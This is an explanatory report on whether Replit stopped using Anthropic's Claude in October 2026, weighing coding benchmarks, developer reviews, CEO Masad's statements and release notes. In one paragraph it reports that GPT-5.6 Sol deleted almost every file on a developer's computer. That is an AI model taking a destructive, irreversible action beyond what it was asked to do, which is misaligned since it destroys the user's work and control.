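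Tests that included Astra were closer. On a Snorkel AI benchmark in which agents design code libraries for other agents to use, Opus 5.5 passed 48.9% of the time, Fable 5.1 passed 47.5%, and Astra passed 45.1% in one harness and 44.1% in Codex. On Snorkel AI's test of senior-level engineering, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%. MindStudio reports that Fable 5.1 scored 70 and Astra scored 67 on an index that combines several coding tests, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The developer Willison quotes the firm as saying Astra led that index on cost efficiency.

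### What developers preferred

Developers who tried Astra in September were more enthusiastic than the benchmarks would suggest. *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (Shumer, 2026) describes it as smarter and more reliable than Fable 5, especially for backend code, the part of an application that handles data out of the user's sight. Shumer made Astra the default for nearly all work. Shumer once told Astra from a phone that a service was down, and the service was running again an hour later. Fable 5.1 came out just after Shumer wrote the review, but early testing of it didn't change most of these opinions.

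Shumer's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol had been much worse, as the model deleted almost every file on his computer. One accident doesn't establish how often the model does this, but Replit would have good reason to find out after the Lemkin affair.

Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, also judged Astra to be a level above. Jozefiak's own agent runs entirely on Anthropic's models, so the praise is more persuasive than an OpenAI enthusiast's would be. However, Astra's largest advantage was in operating a computer, which could help Replit Agent test a website but is a different skill from building one.

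Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, was impressed by the model but couldn't find a way to use it for real software engineering. Ronacher let Astra organize its own work for a weekend on an ambitious project, a new variant of the Python programming language. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens, it had produced nothing of value. Few of Replit's customers would ask for anything like this, and Ronacher didn't give Claude the same job, so the result is stronger evidence about the limits of long unsupervised runs than about which company's model is better.

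Among these testers, Claude kept a clear advantage in visual design. Shumer still used it for design and some 3D work, and rated it higher for visual taste and for creating images and other assets. This matters a lot at Replit, because a shop owner can judge a page's appearance at once but not how well its database is organized. Masad, however, thought that summer that Kimi K3 was better at design than Claude. They may both be right, since Shumer was comparing Claude with OpenAI's model and Masad with Moonshot's. ViBench and Vibe Code Bench provide little evidence about design, because both mainly check whether an application works.

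### Does "consistently better" hold up?

The public evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI's models were consistently better at building applications from scratch. Claude and OpenAI models were nearly tied in the published ViBench results, and in Vals AI's test the best Claude models available in October were slightly ahead of Astra and further ahead of Sol. At changing existing code, Claude was ahead more often than behind. The case for OpenAI's models is strongest in backend work and computer use, though it rests mostly on the judgement of individual developers.

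Masad could still have been right about Replit. His engineers were running the models in Replit's own harness, on the kinds of requests its customers made, and possibly with newer versions than most outsiders had tested. If OpenAI's models won week after week, Replit would have a sound reason to change its default model, regardless of the results in OpenHands. Those wins would show how well the models fit Replit Agent, and to make them convincing Replit would need to publish the scores with the model versions, settings and harness.

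## Did Replit stop using Claude in October 2026?

Replit did not stop using Claude. Masad gave cost, partnership and performance as reasons for a break with Anthropic, but Replit added a new Claude model to its product the day after he spoke and was still running Anthropic's models there in December. The companies' business relationship may have changed, but it is hard to tell how, because Masad described the change in two different ways within about two days.

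### What Masad said on stage

Masad first addressed the question at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. البديل reported that he announced there the end of Replit's cooperation with Anthropic. According to the Brazilian news report *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (Rockweew, 2026), he said that Replit no longer works with Anthropic and that he thinks ChatGPT is better now.

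Rockweew's account is second-hand, since it credits TechCrunch, and البديل's probably is too. Both are also translations, so little can be inferred from their exact wording. Still, the use of "ChatGPT" suggests that Masad wasn't choosing his terms very carefully, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat application and he was comparing Claude with the models Sol and Astra.

Masad also said that Replit had until recently been one of Anthropic's five largest customers. Rockweew gives no spending figure to support this. If he is right, Replit had dropped out of the top five before the conference, either because it was spending less on Claude or because other customers had grown faster.

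Rockweew dates the talk to "Thursday (17)", but 17 October was a Saturday. Moscone Center's listing, *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026*, gives the conference dates as 13 to 15 October, and a local listing from Yerba Buena shows that these were a Tuesday to a Thursday. The news of the remarks came out on 16 October, after the conference had closed.

EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026) reports that Masad was at a San Francisco conference on Thursday 15 October. It covers only his account of how agents prepare support requests for employees, and doesn't name the conference or mention Anthropic. Still, the 15th was the only Thursday of the conference, so he almost certainly made the remarks that day.

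### The anonymous denial

An anonymous source contradicted Masad and said the partnership was continuing, according to البديل. The German report *Streit um Partnerschaft* cites several insiders, and Rockweew cites several sources. All three reports probably rely on the same person, with the number of sources misreported as outlets repeated the story, so they should not be counted as three separate denials.

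The denial is also vague. البديل's report does not indicate whether the person worked for Replit, Anthropic or neither. Someone at Anthropic would have had reason to play down losing a large customer, and someone at Replit might have wanted to reassure a supplier the company still needed. "Partnership" could mean a signed agreement, or only that Replit was still paying for Claude. البديل's own summary describes the partnership as continuing "partly", which is weaker than a flat denial.

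Neither البديل nor Rockweew quotes anyone speaking for Anthropic or OpenAI. The only person to comment by name was Masad.

### The preferred-partner statement

After the panel, Masad gave a more careful description, which Rockweew quotes in Portuguese. He said Replit remained neutral between models and users could still choose Claude or any other model it supports. He said OpenAI was now the "preferred partner" to power Replit Agent because of performance, economics and the strength of the partnership. Rockweew's article appeared at 04:32 UTC on 18 October, Saturday evening in San Francisco, so Masad made this statement at most about two days after the talk.

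He gave the same reasons both times, but on stage he used them to explain why Replit no longer worked with Anthropic, and afterwards to explain why it preferred OpenAI. A company can prefer one supplier and still buy a lot from another.

Masad didn't withdraw the earlier remark, at least in the words Rockweew quotes. He said that users could choose Anthropic's models, but that doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic was still a partner. He also didn't explain what a preferred partner gets, which could be default model status, a larger share of the work that Replit assigns automatically, or joint publicity.

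### Which models did Replit offer?

Claude was still prominent in Replit's documentation a few months before Disrupt. In July 2026 Replit described a feature that runs the same prompt on up to four models at once, and two of the four models in its example were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The guide to Replit Design from the same month marked Fable 5 as the recommended model, ahead of Kimi K3, which Masad preferred for design.

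This table lists the new models for Replit Agent that appear in Replit's release notes from mid-September to 13 November, the weeks around the conference. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes.

| Release notes | New OpenAI models | New Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna Fast | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 October | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
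| 16 October | None | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 30 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | None |

Replit introduced three new Claude models in three weeks, the last of them the day after Masad said the two companies were no longer working together. Engineers had presumably prepared that release before he spoke, so it doesn't show how Replit responded to his remarks. But a company about to drop a supplier would have had little reason to add that supplier's newest small model.

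Replit was still getting new Claude models in the middle of October. This matters because losing access to new models was an important part of the damage when Anthropic turned away from Windsurf and OpenAI from Cursor.

Replit did not announce the removal of Claude in any of the notes up to 13 November, but this is limited evidence that Claude remained available because the notes don't record every change. For example, Replit never announced Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra there, although its engineers published production data on both at the end of September. For the same reason, the absence of new Claude models from the notes after 16 October means little. Replit tells customers to rely on the list inside the product, since availability can vary between accounts.

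The best evidence for the period after mid-November is Replit's incident notice of 2 December, "Anthropic Models Facing Issues", which came nearly seven weeks after Disrupt. The fault began at 03:54 UTC, according to outages.live, a site that collects notices from companies' official status pages. Replit is unlikely to have warned customers about trouble with Anthropic's models if none of them could use those models. The notice does not show how many customers were using Claude by then, or for what.

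### What did Replit tell its enterprise customers?

Shortly before this, Replit had given large companies more control over models, which would have made it awkward for Replit to drop Claude. According to Releasebot, enterprise administrators could set a policy for each model provider from 21 August, choosing "Enable all", "Enable selected" or "Disabled". A week later, Replit made model routing the default for these customers but restricted it to the models their administrators allowed.

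Suppose an insurance company has approved Anthropic's models and disabled OpenAI's, perhaps because its lawyers have reviewed only Anthropic's contract. OpenAI's status as preferred partner wouldn't affect that company's work, because the router can't send any of it to OpenAI. If Replit withdrew Claude, the insurer would have to approve another provider before its staff could keep building.

Customers like this were becoming more valuable to Replit. البديل reports that enterprise customers' share of its revenue rose from 2% in 2025 to 15% in 2026. Even if few of Replit's customers allowed only Claude, removing a major provider at short notice would have put the fastest-growing part of its business at risk.

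The published notes contain no such warning to enterprise customers. In them, Replit announced Claude Haiku 5.5 for Core and Pro subscribers and GPT-6.1 Terra for Pro and Enterprise customers. This small difference could mean companies were getting OpenAI's models sooner, but two announcements are too few to establish that. Replit could also have told its enterprise customers more in private.

### Did an agreement end while Claude stayed available?

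The terms between Replit and Anthropic are private, so the three plausible explanations for the conflicting statements are all inferences. One is that Replit ended an agreement with Anthropic but kept buying Claude as an ordinary customer. The agreement might have covered a discount, help from engineers, or access to unreleased models. Replit's documented route for buying Claude is through Google Cloud, so it could have ended such an agreement without interrupting its access to the models.

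This would make both of Masad's statements roughly true. Replit would no longer be working with Anthropic to plan launches, but its users could still choose Claude. It would also explain why he spoke afterwards about the choice of models rather than a continuing partnership.

The continued use of Claude in December doesn't rule this out, even if Replit was planning to leave altogether, because such agreements can take months to wind down. OpenAI proposed to give Cursor 76 days, and the same period counted from Masad's talk would have lasted until 30 December.

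However, nobody has described an agreement that ended. The anonymous source said the partnership continued, though that person may have meant only that Replit was still buying Claude. If Replit bought everything through Google, it may have had no separate contract with Anthropic to end. If Replit still gets early access to unreleased Claude models, as it did in 2025, the two companies are working together much as before.

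### Did only the default model change?

Rockweew interprets the news to mean that Replit now uses OpenAI's models by default, with Claude available as an alternative. This interpretation fits Masad's later statement and the anonymous denial, and it does not depend on a hidden contract.

But Replit's default model is no longer obvious. In April, Replit announced that Power mode ran on Claude Opus 4.7. By October, subscribers started in Free Mode on OpenAI's Luna, and those who selected Power or Max could let the router choose the model.

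An OpenAI model had therefore already become the default in August, eight weeks before Disrupt. If the default changed again in October, the change was probably in the router. Replit could have adjusted it to send more of the demanding work in Power and Max to Sol and Astra. That wouldn't have changed the menu or required a release note, which may be why the release notes don't mention such a change.

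Rockweew adds that the switch drastically reduced Anthropic's requests and revenue from Replit. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and much of any drop could have come with Free Mode in August.

### Did Masad overstate the change?

If "working with" Anthropic includes running its models, Masad's claim on stage was false when he made it. The strongest evidence is his own later statement, in which he claimed much less and acknowledged that customers could still use Claude. The release of Haiku 5.5 the next day also supports this conclusion.

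He also had a reason to simplify, because Replit was planning more launches with OpenAI, and a complete break with Anthropic made a better story than a change in how software divides up requests. He may equally have answered too quickly. Either explanation would fit with his calling OpenAI's models "ChatGPT".

The best explanation of the evidence is that Replit changed its default and Masad overstated the change. Replit had probably been giving OpenAI's models more of the work that it assigns automatically, and Masad described that as the end of the relationship. He may even have been talking about the changes Replit made in August, in which case nothing new happened in October.

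The possibility that an agreement ended deserves less weight, because the main evidence for it is Masad's stage remark, which he then replaced with a weaker one. But it can't be dismissed, because he knew the terms of Replit's contracts, and an executive who has just let an agreement lapse might well say that the two companies no longer work together.
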